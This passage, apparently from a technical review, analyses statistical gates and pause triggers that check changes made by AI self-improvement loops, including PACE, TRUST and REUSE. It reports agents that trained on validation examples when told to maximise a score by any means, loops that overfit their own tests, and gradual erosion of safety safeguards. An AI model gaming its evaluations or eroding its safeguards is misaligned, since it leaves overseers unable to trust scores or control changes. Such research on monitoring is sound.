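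Suppose a loop tests 20 candidates a day on 400 items, and six of them are 2 points worse than the incumbent. The greedy gate accepts one of these worse candidates about every two days. A trigger that monitors 50 suites takes about 22 checkpoints to detect a single 2-point drop, and in that time the gate would accept about a dozen such candidates. Improvements accepted in the same weeks could also mask part of the damage. If the gate accepted only one worse candidate a month, the trigger would usually have to detect only one regression at a time.

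### PACE and the error per candidate

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, replaces the greedy rule with a betting test like the e-processes described earlier. As in McNemar's test, both versions attempt the same items and only their disagreements count. An item that only the candidate passes is a win, and one that only the incumbent passes is a loss. The evidence E starts at 1, and each disagreement changes it to

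E × (1 + λ) after a win, or E × (1 − λ) after a loss.

With PACE's default bet of λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the evidence E by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%, and rejects it if the items run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are at most as likely as losses, so by Ville's inequality E has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

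In this invented sequence, the candidate wins ten disagreements and loses one:

| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | win | win | loss | win | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Evidence | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

The gate accepts at the eleventh disagreement. Without the loss, it would have accepted after eight wins. Four wins and two losses, as in Gao and colleagues' example, would leave the evidence at only 1.27.

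A gate like this would leave the trigger far fewer harmful changes to detect. In the loop with 20 candidates a day, a candidate 2 points worse wins only 40% of the disagreements, and the evidence for it has at most about a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 20. The gate would therefore accept such a candidate at most about once a month. But it would reject most small improvements. With a bet of 0.5, the evidence tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate 2 points better wins only 60% of them, and on 400 items it would pass about one time in five.

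ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are very small by late-2026 standards. The loop edited only the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. The main task was school mathematics. Every round used the same 40 items, and a separate set of 120 items was used to check the decisions. In a controlled test with five random seeds, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the loop could remove.

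With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy gate accepted 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate items. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it accepted 3.0 changes per run, and 30% brought no improvement. PACE accepted one change in every run, and it was always a real improvement. Both gates gained about 57 points on the smaller model. On the larger one, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy gate 54, but the greedy gate's results varied so much between seeds that this difference could be due to chance.

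Another test had no planted improvement to find, and the models answered with their usual randomness. Over three seeds per model, the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and kept performance at about the starting level.

These results clearly show that greedy acceptance is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence of how well PACE works. PACE accepted only ten changes in the controlled test, so even with no errors observed, its true share of false acceptances could be as high as 26%. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did equally well there. The planted improvement was also unusually easy to detect. To reach the threshold of 20, a candidate has to lead by at least eight items, which is 20 points on a 40-item set. When ZayxShawn planted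 a smaller, 18-point improvement, PACE gained only 14 points on average.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine and SEA

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence and limits the probability that the loop ever accepts a change that brings no improvement.

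For each item, X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. The evidence is a weighted average over several bet sizes λ of the product of (1 + λX) across items. With pass/fail items and one bet size, this is the same as PACE's evidence. However, the threshold rises from one test to the next. The k-th candidate to reach the test must have evidence of at least 1/αₖ, where

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

The probability of any false acceptance in the run is at most the sum of these error levels, which is δ over an unlimited number of tests. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change improves the score, and the incumbent's true score never falls.

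The proof requires the loop to finalize the candidate before drawing the test items, because reusing old results creates dependence between the two. A failed test also uses up its share of the budget, so restarting the loop must not reset k. The loop must not edit the evaluator or the budget record either. To avoid wasting the budget, the loop can first screen candidates on a few separate items and test only the promising ones.

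Wu and colleagues simulated four settings, each with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, and set both α and δ to 5%. When every test used the same 5% level, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs contained at least one false acceptance. With the run-level budget, only 0.15% to 0.20% did. The fixed level led to so few false acceptances partly because the screen rejected about two-thirds of the useless candidates. Almost all the false acceptances that the budget prevented were of changes with no effect, and even with the fixed level, no more than one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

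The budget made improvements harder to accept. When the best candidates won 62.5% of comparisons, the loop accepted 5.0 improvements per run instead of 5.4 and used 20% more test items. When the best won only 55%, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3. Such a candidate had a 28.7% chance of passing the test at the fixed level, but only a 4.6% chance under the budget if it was the tenth to be tested. Even the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have accepted that tenth candidate only 14.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from each test is bounded in this way, the loop will accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs.

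They also ran the gate on a real image classifier, with 25,000 comparisons per test. It accepted a change that raised accuracy by 11.9 points. It then rejected a candidate that had looked 0.4 points better during development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the test. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions from one run are too few to estimate its error rate.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this gate in SEA, an architecture in which a frozen language model improves the prompts, tools and settings around it. SEA's gate calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average gain that remains valid however often the loop checks it. Because an edit can change the situations that the agent will face, the gate subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the two versions' reward distributions.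 It accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small tolerated loss. The k-th test has an error level of

δₖ = δ₀/(3.39 × k × log²(k + 1)).

These levels also add up to the total budget, but they fall more slowly than Wu and colleagues' levels in long runs.

There is little evidence yet of how well SEA's gate works. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for all the other scheduled controllers combined, so Sengupta left the gate out of the full system's runs on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In a separate run with the gate active, it accepted no edits. That run solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 for a control run with every algorithm switched off. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, since no edit took effect. The full system solved 34 tasks, so its gain over the control was smaller than the one attributed to chance. Each result comes from a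 single run, and Sengupta does not prove that the combined loop is safe.

### TRUST and the share of harmful changes

Gao and colleagues aim for a middle course with their gate, TRUST. They define the false evolution rate (FER) as the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least ε:

FER = E[harmful accepted changes / all accepted changes],

where a run with no accepted changes counts as zero. In their main experiments, ε is 10 points and the limit on the FER, q, is 30%. A change that costs 9 points therefore doesn't count as harmful, although such losses can accumulate over a run.

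TRUST converts the score difference D on each item to Y = (1 + D)/2, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The evidence is the product over items of

1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where η is the size of the bet and u is (1 − ε)/2, or 0.45, plus a small correction for reused items. Without the correction, a bet of 0.5 multiplies the evidence by 1.61 for a win, 1.06 for a tie and 0.5 for a loss. Ties help the candidate because they are evidence against a 10-point loss. TRUST averages the evidence over four bet sizes and accepts the candidate when the average reaches 1/αₜ.

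The error level αₜ depends on how many changes the gate has accepted. If R is that number and cₜ is the part of the budget that the loop assigns to round t, then αₜ = cₜ(R + 1), up to a fixed maximum. With q = 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds, cₜ is 1%. The threshold, 1/αₜ, is then 100 before the first acceptance, 50 after one and 20 after four.

The threshold can fall in this way because one error matters less among many acceptances. If the gate accepts a harmful change in round t, that change makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of all acceptances. The chance of accepting it is at most αₜ, so it adds at most cₜ to the expected share of harmful changes among acceptances, and the cₜ sum to at most q. A language model can increase cₜ for candidates that look promising. Its mistakes may waste budget but do not invalidate the limit, because the loop fixes αₜ before the test results are known.

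Gao and colleagues compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Each of the six benchmark-model pairs had five runs of 30 rounds, with up to 40 validation items per round and 300 held-out items to measure the results. The starting agents had planted weaknesses, as in ZayxShawn's controlled test. The table shows averages over the six pairs. An accepted change counts as false if it did not improve the held-out score, which is a stricter standard than the FER with a 10-point margin. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier score during a run.

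| Gate | Final gain (points) | False share of accepted changes | Improving candidates accepted | Maximum drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Run-level budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | under 1% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.047 |

TRUST made far fewer errors than the greedy gate and still finished with a slightly higher average gain. Its advantage over PACE is less certain. TRUST gained more in all six combinations, but the difference was at most about one standard error in five of them. The difference in false shares is not meaningful, because only two of TRUST's 30 runs and one of PACE's contained a false acceptance.

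The experiment is also weak evidence about run-level budgets in general. The Hoeffding test assumes very little about the scores, so it requires large leads. By Wu and colleagues' formula, a candidate tested on 40 items needs a lead of more than 32 points to pass the first test and 47 points to pass the tenth. A fifth gate, which used a Bernstein test with the same budget, never accepted a candidate. A betting test would have been a fairer comparison.

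TRUST's results also depend heavily on the margin. On one question-answering benchmark, it accepted no changes with a margin of zero. With a margin of 15 points, 58% of its accepted changes were false and the average drawdown was 5.3 points.

### Is a run-level correction worth its cost?

ZayxShawn argues that testing each candidate at a fixed level is enough, and that correcting for the number of tests makes a gate too cautious. The evidence is a comparison with a method that controls the false discovery rate over a stream of tests. At a level of 1%, that method missed the planted improvement, and with only 20 items it gained 41 points instead of 57. But the comparison did not test a run-level budget like Wu and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues agree that run-level control is too strict in practice, but object that PACE's guarantee covers only one round.

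ZayxShawn's position is stronger when the test set is small. With PACE's bet of 0.5, a candidate always needs eight straight wins to pass. With the same bet and Wu and colleagues' budget, it needs 10 straight wins at the first test, 19 at the tenth and 26 at the fortieth. On a 40-item set, the fortieth candidate would have to beat the incumbent by at least 65 points, so even the planted 57-point improvement would fail if the loop found it that late.

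The error rate on such a small set is also below the 5% limit. If two equally good versions disagree on 12 of the 40 items, the candidate has a 0.8% chance of reaching 20. ZayxShawn's experiments therefore could not show much accumulation of errors.

With 400 items, a useless candidate passes PACE about 3% to 4% of the time, so a loop that tests 100 of them will accept about three or four. The share of accepted changes that are false depends on how many candidates are good. Suppose a gate accepts 5% of useless candidates and 80% of good ones. If half of all candidates are good, about 6% of the accepted changes are false. If one in five is good, the share is 20%. At the rate in Karpathy's autoresearch run, where 20 of 700 experiments produced improvements, the share would be 68%.

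A run-level budget prevents this accumulation but requires more items per test, which is manageable if the operators can draw enough of them. The paired test that needed about 1,550 items to detect a 2-point difference would, under Wu and colleagues' budget, need about 4,300 if it were the tenth test in the run and about 6,900 if it were the hundredth.

The choice also depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. Wu and colleagues' simulations suggest that most of the errors a run-level budget prevents are acceptances of changes with no effect, which leave performance where it was. PACE's 5% level already stops nearly all candidates that are 2 points worse. It is much weaker against a candidate that is 0.2 points worse, which can pass up to 4% of the time, but each such mistake does little harm on its own. A fixed level per candidate is therefore reasonable for ordinary abilities if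 a pause trigger also monitors the system. The stronger guarantee of a run-level budget makes more sense for a gate on a safety property, where a single bad change may be unacceptable and operators can justify the extra items.

### What passes through every gate

A gate tests one change on one objective, so Wu and colleagues' guarantee that the score never falls applies only to the score the gate measures. A change that improves coding can damage translation without violating the guarantee. If each accepted change has a 2% chance of damaging some ability that the gate does not test, the chance of at least one such regression after 50 accepted changes is 64%. A stricter error level does not make an accepted change safer for untested abilities.

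Accepted changes can also interact. The gate tests each candidate on top of all earlier changes, so it can detect a bad combination only if the combination affects the tested items. Gao and colleagues give an example from a question-answering agent under a greedy gate. The loop stored the answer to a validation question about a Lady Gaga album in the agent's memory, which raised the validation score. The agent later retrieved this memory for a question about another artist's album because both contained the word "album". Retrieving a memory also made the agent's routing component keep fewer source paragraphs, and it dropped one that the agent needed. The average held-out score fell from 54.6% to 48.0%; 13 items got worse and none improved.

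Testing every candidate on all 50 suites would catch more of these problems, but it would require many more test items and wrongly reject more harmless changes. With 400 items per suite and 20 candidates a day, the gate would need 400,000 items a day, compared with 20,000 for the trigger, which tests the combined effect of a day's accepted changes at once. If each suite had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless change, and their errors were independent, only 8% of harmless changes would pass all 50.

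## When the loop learns from the tests that judge it

A statistical gate assumes that its test items had no influence on the candidate. In a loop that reuses its items, this is true only in the first round. The proposer, which generates candidates, builds on changes that scored well, so later candidates partly reflect the quirks of those items. Sun, Zeng and colleagues call this adaptive dependence in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026).

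*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a chain of analyses on one dataset S, where each step uses S and the outputs of all earlier steps. An ordinary test guarantees that, for any fixed earlier outputs, the next result is probably right for a random draw of S. But the loop's earlier outputs depend on S, so the guarantee no longer applies, even if the operators correct for the number of tests.

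Adaptive dependence causes an acceptance gate to accept useless changes and a pause trigger to miss regressions. If the loop adapts to the trigger's items, its score on them can stay high while its performance on all other items falls.

### Random guesses that pass a corrected test

Suppose a test set contains 400 yes/no questions, and a proposer submits 100 sets of coin-toss answers. Each set has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The best of the 100 will typically score about 56%. A Bonferroni correction for 101 tests at the 5% level requires a score of about 58%, so it protects against this kind of luck.

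For its last submission, the proposer takes the 50 or so sets that scored above 50% and answers each question by majority vote among them. Because the proposer picked these sets for scoring well, each matches the answer key on about 52% of the questions. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 61%, which easily passes the corrected test, but its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. With 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 81% on the original questions.

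This example follows Blum and Hardt's attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). They prove that the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n items. The Bonferroni correction fails because it allows for only 101 tests, while the scores on these same items determined which of 2¹⁰⁰ possible votes became the last submission.

Ordinary analysis can produce the same effect even when nobody intends to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the label. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. A loop that accumulates changes that improve its score works in much the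 same way.

### Limiting what a test reveals

If the analyst fixes all questions before seeing any data, n items are enough to answer exponentially many of them accurately. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that when each question can depend on earlier answers, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ of them, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. In the paper's attack, the analyst uses about n² questions to identify one item in the hidden sample, then repeats this until almost the whole sample is known. Questions tailored to those items then get wrong answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowers the limit to about n², which an efficient method in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014)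 roughly achieves.

These results concern an adversary who wants a numerical answer to every question. A test that reveals less can be reused for much longer. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It can answer exponentially many questions, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second simulation with 20 useful variables, the analyst still found a good classifier.

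Their second method, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of yeses. Its guarantee comes from counting. Suppose the answers so far could have formed only N different sequences. Each sequence leads to a next test that does not otherwise depend on the data, so if each such test has an error probability of at most β, the chance of an error is at most Nβ. For scores between 0 and 1, a measured score then lies within

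√(log(2N/δ)/(2n))

of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ. What the loop has learned enters this bound only through the logarithm of N.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies the same idea to leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by at least a margin η, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the published score can change only about 1/η times, which keeps the number of possible histories small. With k submissions and n test examples, the error grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even many submissions add little to it. When Blum and Hardt simulated the voting attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed close to what chance alone would produce.

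The proven limit is very loose for small test sets. With 400 items and 100 submissions, it allows an error of more than 40 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for the same protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. The same may apply to loops in which several proposers share what they learn.

### REUSE

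Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, turns the counting argument into an acceptance gate. With probability at least 1 − α, every change it accepts in the whole run is a real improvement. The procedure for pass/fail items is as follows:

1. Before the run, the operators draw n test items that played no part in development.
2. In each round, the proposer generates K candidates from development data and the gate's past decisions.
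3. The gate runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same n items and applies the exact coin-toss test to their disagreements.
4. A candidate passes if its p-value is below a level that depends on the round and on the number of earlier acceptances. If several pass, the gate accepts the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The proposer learns which candidate the gate accepted, if any, but sees no scores or item results.

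Suppose the gate has accepted p changes before round t. Those acceptances could have come in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have been any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds. With one candidate per round, for example, one acceptance before round 4 allows three histories. REUSE gives each comparison the error budget

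δ = α × wₜ × vₚ / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹),

with wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) and vₚ = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The weights wₜ spread the budget over the rounds, and the weights vₚ spread it over the possible numbers of acceptances. The extra factor of K covers the choice among the current candidates.

The proof covers every history that could occur. For any one history, the proposer's inputs are fixed, so the candidates do not depend on the test items and the coin-toss test is valid. Multiplying δ by the number of histories and by K gives αwₜvₚ. Each set of weights adds up to at most one, so the total over all rounds and acceptance counts is at most α. This total includes the comparisons the gate actually makes.

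REUSE normally spends half of each δ on the test and half on a lower confidence bound for the size of the gain. For large n, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect is about

√(2d × log(2/δ)/n),

where d is the disagreement rate. The threshold rises with every round and every acceptance. With 2,000 items, a disagreement rate of 10%, one candidate per round and an α of 5%, it is 2.3 points at the first test. By round 100, after ten acceptances, it has risen to 6.9 points.

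Some of this growing strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that receives only the gate's decisions but can still get a worthless candidate past any gate whose threshold rises too slowly. It attaches a useless feature to each small real improvement, with the improvement sized so that the gate accepts only when the useless feature happens to do well on the test items. After P acceptances, it combines the P lucky features into one candidate. The gate can reject this candidate only if the square of its threshold, measured in standard errors, grows at about the rate P × log(Kt/P). REUSE's squared threshold grows at roughly this rate. The proof covers one broad class of threshold rules and uses graded scores, so it doesn't rule out a better method for pass/fail items.

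### An early budget against an even split

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from 54 features of the land. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a small classification program. Each run reused one set of either 2,000 or 10,000 test items, with 30 runs at each size. The researchers used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

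Splitting a 5% error budget evenly over 200 × 8 = 1,600 possible comparisons leaves only 0.00003 for each. REUSE avoided most of these comparisons by letting the proposer improve a draft on 20,000 development examples. Only drafts that were significantly better there went to the reused test set, about four per run with 2,000 test items. As a result, K was 1 in the budget formula, and t counted only these tests. The table shows the error levels if the gate accepts every draft.

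| Test | REUSE's level for the test | Even split | Detectable improvement with REUSE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00625 | 0.00003 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.00069 | 0.00003 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.00017 | 0.00003 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 3.2 |

The last column again assumes 2,000 items and 10% disagreement. An early budget is better when a loop runs few tests and finds its largest improvements first, because an even split reserves most of its budget for comparisons that may never matter.

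The next table compares REUSE with three other gates. "Best of K" accepts the candidate with the largest positive gain on the test set. The "PACE-style" gate tests each candidate at the 5% level with a fixed number of items. The gains in the table are measured on the separate examples.

| Gate | False / all accepted, 2,000 items | Gain (points) | False / all accepted, 10,000 items | Gain (points) |
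|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| PACE-style | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| Even split | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE clearly did best with 2,000 items, matching the greedy gate's gain with no false acceptances. But most of its advantage over the even split probably came from screening on development data. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that tested a candidate in every round, it accepted only 1.0 changes per run with 2,000 items, compared with 1.3 for the even split. With 10,000 items it accepted 3.3, compared with 6.5.

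The experiment also doesn't show that counting histories prevented any errors, because the even split made no false acceptances either, even though it ignores adaptive dependence and let the proposer see the test scores. The results come from a single tabular task with a small proposer limited to a menu of model settings. A stronger proposer that writes its own code or prompts could fit the test items in many more ways.

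Even the greedy gate's test set stayed fairly accurate. After 200 rounds on the same 2,000 items, it overstated the total gain by 0.43 points, with a standard error of 0.11.

### Why benchmarks often survive reuse

Other studies have also found less overfitting than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) review this research in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign of serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt had already found a similar result in one Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions,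 where the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard gave nearly the same ranking.

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies have short descriptions. A good training recipe may be only a few familiar choices, which cannot carry much information about individual test items. The voting attack, by contrast, needs a record of which random guesses did well. To test their proposal, they had a Claude agent search for good models on eight datasets, giving it a score from a reused validation set after each attempt. Another agent compressed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from this message and the training data alone. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the rebuilt model matched the original to within 5%.

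They also replaced the numerical scores with a single bit indicating whether the agent's model had beaten the previous best. The agents did at least as well on held-out data in all eight cases, which suggests that loop operators can hide the scores without losing much progress.

The agents overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Agents often trained directly on the validation examples. Models rebuilt from short messages lost this false advantage. Flagging the checkpoints whose scores the rebuilt models failed to reproduce caught all 38 cases, with 6 false alarms among the other 64.

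This evidence is reassuring but incomplete for improvement loops. The seven datasets with countable examples had validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, while many loops use 40 or 400. Bertran and colleagues' bound for the seventh improvement in 50 attempts is 4.7 points with 5,000 items, but the same formula gives 17 points with 400. Their agents had no access to the validation examples in the normal runs, whereas a loop that edits an agent's memory may store facts about individual test items. The loop in Gao and colleagues' study, for example, stored the answer to a question about an album. A public benchmark may also have been in a language model's original training data, and limiting feedback does not remove the effect of that exposure.

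### Sealed results and fresh items for a trigger

In the running example, the operators draw 400 fresh items per suite every day. Adaptive dependence is then harmless, because the operators choose the items that test each checkpoint only after that checkpoint exists. Even a proposer that has seen every earlier score cannot have fitted its changes to those items. But 50 suites need 7.3 million items a year at this rate, so most operators will have to reuse items.

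A pause trigger can reuse test items more safely than a gate can. Until the first alarm, the loop learns only that it may continue, even if it runs for years, provided that the operators hide the scores from it. At any checkpoint before that alarm, only one history is possible, in which no alarm has occurred, so N = 1 in the bound.

Publishing the results removes this advantage. The table applies the bound to one suite with 400 fixed items and a δ of 5%.

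| What the loop has learned | Possible histories (N) | Largest gap between measured and true score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm so far | 1 | 6.8 |
| The day and suite of one alarm, over 200 days and 50 suites | 10,000 | 12.7 |
| Ten daily scores on this suite | 401¹⁰ | 28 |

These are worst-case limits. The voting attack would gain only about 4 points from ten published scores, and Bertran and colleagues' results suggest an ordinary proposer would gain less. But the operators cannot know in advance how much their loop will adapt, and sealing the scores has almost no downside.

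The trigger also needs different items from the gate. A gate that tests 20 candidates a day makes 1,000 decisions in 50 days. If it accepts 50 candidates, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible decision histories, and the bound for 400 items rises to 50 points. A trigger that used the same items could therefore offer no useful guarantee, even if the gate had revealed only its decisions.

People can also pass information to the loop. If an engineer sees the sealed coding score fall and tells the loop to work on coding, the proposer has learned something from the trigger's items. Operators should record each such message as they would an alarm and count it in N. Engineers who investigate an alarm will usually need to read the failed items, and then retiring the suite's items is simpler than calculating how much the loop might learn.

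A sealed pool reduces the number of new items this requires. Suppose the operators collect 12,000 items for each suite, a month's supply at the daily rate, and draw 400 of them at random for each checkpoint. The pool may be slightly harder or easier than the full range of possible items, but on Wang's distribution this offset is typically 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a fixed set of 400. The operators need 600,000 items to start. If they have to replace one suite's pool after each of ten alarms a year, they need another 120,000 items a year instead of 7.3 million.

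Operators should also set aside some new items to check for unnoticed leaks. As Recht and colleagues did, they can write new items in the same way as the old ones and run the current version on both. With 2,500 new items and the full pool of 12,000, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points at a pass rate of 80%, so the check would usually detect an advantage of 2.2 points or more on the old items. Operators can also run the starting version on both sets to see whether the new items are simply harder.

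## Choice of reference level and slow decline

The calculations so far assume that a healthy system scores 80% on every suite for the whole run. But an improvement loop changes the system, and after a hundred accepted changes the true pass rate on a suite may be 88% or 74%. The operators must therefore choose a reference level, the performance with which the trigger compares each new checkpoint. If they choose poorly, the system can lose 10 or 20 points without an alarm, even if they have measured the noise correctly.

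### Four reference levels

The simplest reference level is the score of a fixed starting version. This level never moves, so losses below it cannot accumulate unnoticed, but it does not protect later gains. If the coding score rises from 80% to 90%, it can fall back to 80% before any evidence counts toward a pause.

Most acceptance gates instead use the last accepted version as the reference. Successive versions are usually similar, so a paired comparison between them has little noise. However, any loss that comes with an accepted change becomes part of the next reference level.

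Using the best version so far as the reference level protects every gain, but operators can easily mistake a lucky score for a real record. If a system's true score stays at 80%, the highest of 100 daily scores will typically be about 85%. A rule that pauses the loop whenever a score falls more than 4 points below the record would then raise a false alarm on about two days in three. To avoid this, operators can retest the record version on fresh items and keep only the second score.

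A forecast trend is a line fitted to recent scores and extended to the next checkpoint. It can reveal a sudden drop in a system that is otherwise improving. But if the system declines steadily, the forecast soon declines with it, and the decline can go undetected. A forecast that keeps rising after the system stops improving can also cause a false alarm. If the system had been gaining 0.1 points per checkpoint, the forecast will be 5 points too high after 50 checkpoints, although the system has not got worse.

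Useful trades are difficult to handle under all four. Suppose a change raises the coding score by 5 points and lowers the translation score by 3. An alarm on the translation suite is correct, but the operators may still want to keep the change. Monitoring only the average of the two scores would prevent the alarm, but it would also let the loop lose all translation ability in exchange for a large enough gain in coding. It is safer to set a tolerance margin for each suite, the largest loss the rule accepts, and let people decide on trades that exceed it.

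A problem is even harder to detect when the safety score holds steady while capability rises, because comparing the score with past scores will not reveal it. Suppose the system always refuses 98% of harmful requests. At first it can carry out only a tenth of the requests it fails to refuse, and later it can carry out half. The share of harmful requests that it fulfils then rises from 0.2% to 1%. The refusal rate would have to rise to 99.6% to keep that share at 0.2%, so the operators need an absolute limit on the outcome as well as a reference level. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) also shows that measured harm can stay low while a loop removes redundant safeguards.

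### How slow decline escapes

Suppose again that the pass rate on one suite falls by 0.1 points per checkpoint, which adds up to 10 points after 100 checkpoints. Each drop is far too small to show up between consecutive scores. At a disagreement rate of 10%, a single paired test would need about 620,000 items to detect it reliably.

A CUSUM of these daily changes does not help. If it is designed to detect a 2-point drop, a steady loss of less than 1 point per checkpoint adds no evidence of decline on average, however long it lasts.

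With a fixed reference level of 80%, the daily losses add up. After t checkpoints the score is 0.1t points too low, or 0.05t standard errors, and the CUSUM for a 2-point drop gains 0.05t − 0.5 on average. This is negative for the first nine checkpoints and zero at the tenth. After m more checkpoints, ignoring noise, the total is

0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + m) = 0.025m(m + 1).

The threshold of 6.9, which guarantees an ARL of 1,000, requires m = 17. The alarm therefore comes after about 27 checkpoints, when the system has lost 2.7 points. With the calibrated threshold of 5.1, it comes after 24. Noise usually makes the alarm come slightly earlier, because the total is often above zero when the evidence starts to accumulate. If the chart is one of 50 and needs a threshold of 10.8, the alarm comes after about 31 checkpoints.

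The table compares the four reference levels for this decline, again ignoring noise. In the last column, the decline begins after the system has improved from 80% to 90%.

| Reference level | Decline from 80% | Decline from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting version | alarm after 27 checkpoints | alarm after 127 checkpoints |
| Last accepted version | no evidence | no evidence |
| Best version so far, retested | alarm after 27 checkpoints | alarm after 22 checkpoints |
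| Forecast trend | no evidence once the forecast slopes down | the same |

A decline that stops early can go undetected even with a fixed reference level. If the pass rate settles at 79.2%, the CUSUM for a 2-point drop falls by 0.1 units per checkpoint on average and keeps returning to zero. It will eventually raise an alarm, but only by chance.

Safety can decline in the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that loses 1% of its safety compliance per generation. No single comparison would flag such a small loss, but after 50 generations the system has lost about 40%. Measured declines can have a different shape. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experience from harmless tasks only, and researchers attacked them after every 20 learning steps. The attacks' success rate rose sharply at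 first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Comparing each version with the previous one could reveal the early jump, but if the operators missed it, later comparisons would look normal.

### Tolerance margins that add up

A gate with a tolerance margin accepts candidates that are slightly worse than the incumbent on some tasks. This is often sensible because the gate would otherwise reject many useful changes for tiny or nonexistent losses. But if the margin is 0.5 points and is measured from the last accepted version, the system can lose 20 points over 40 acceptances. Gao and colleagues also measure TRUST's tolerance from the last accepted version, and their lower bound on the final gain subtracts the losses tolerated in every round.

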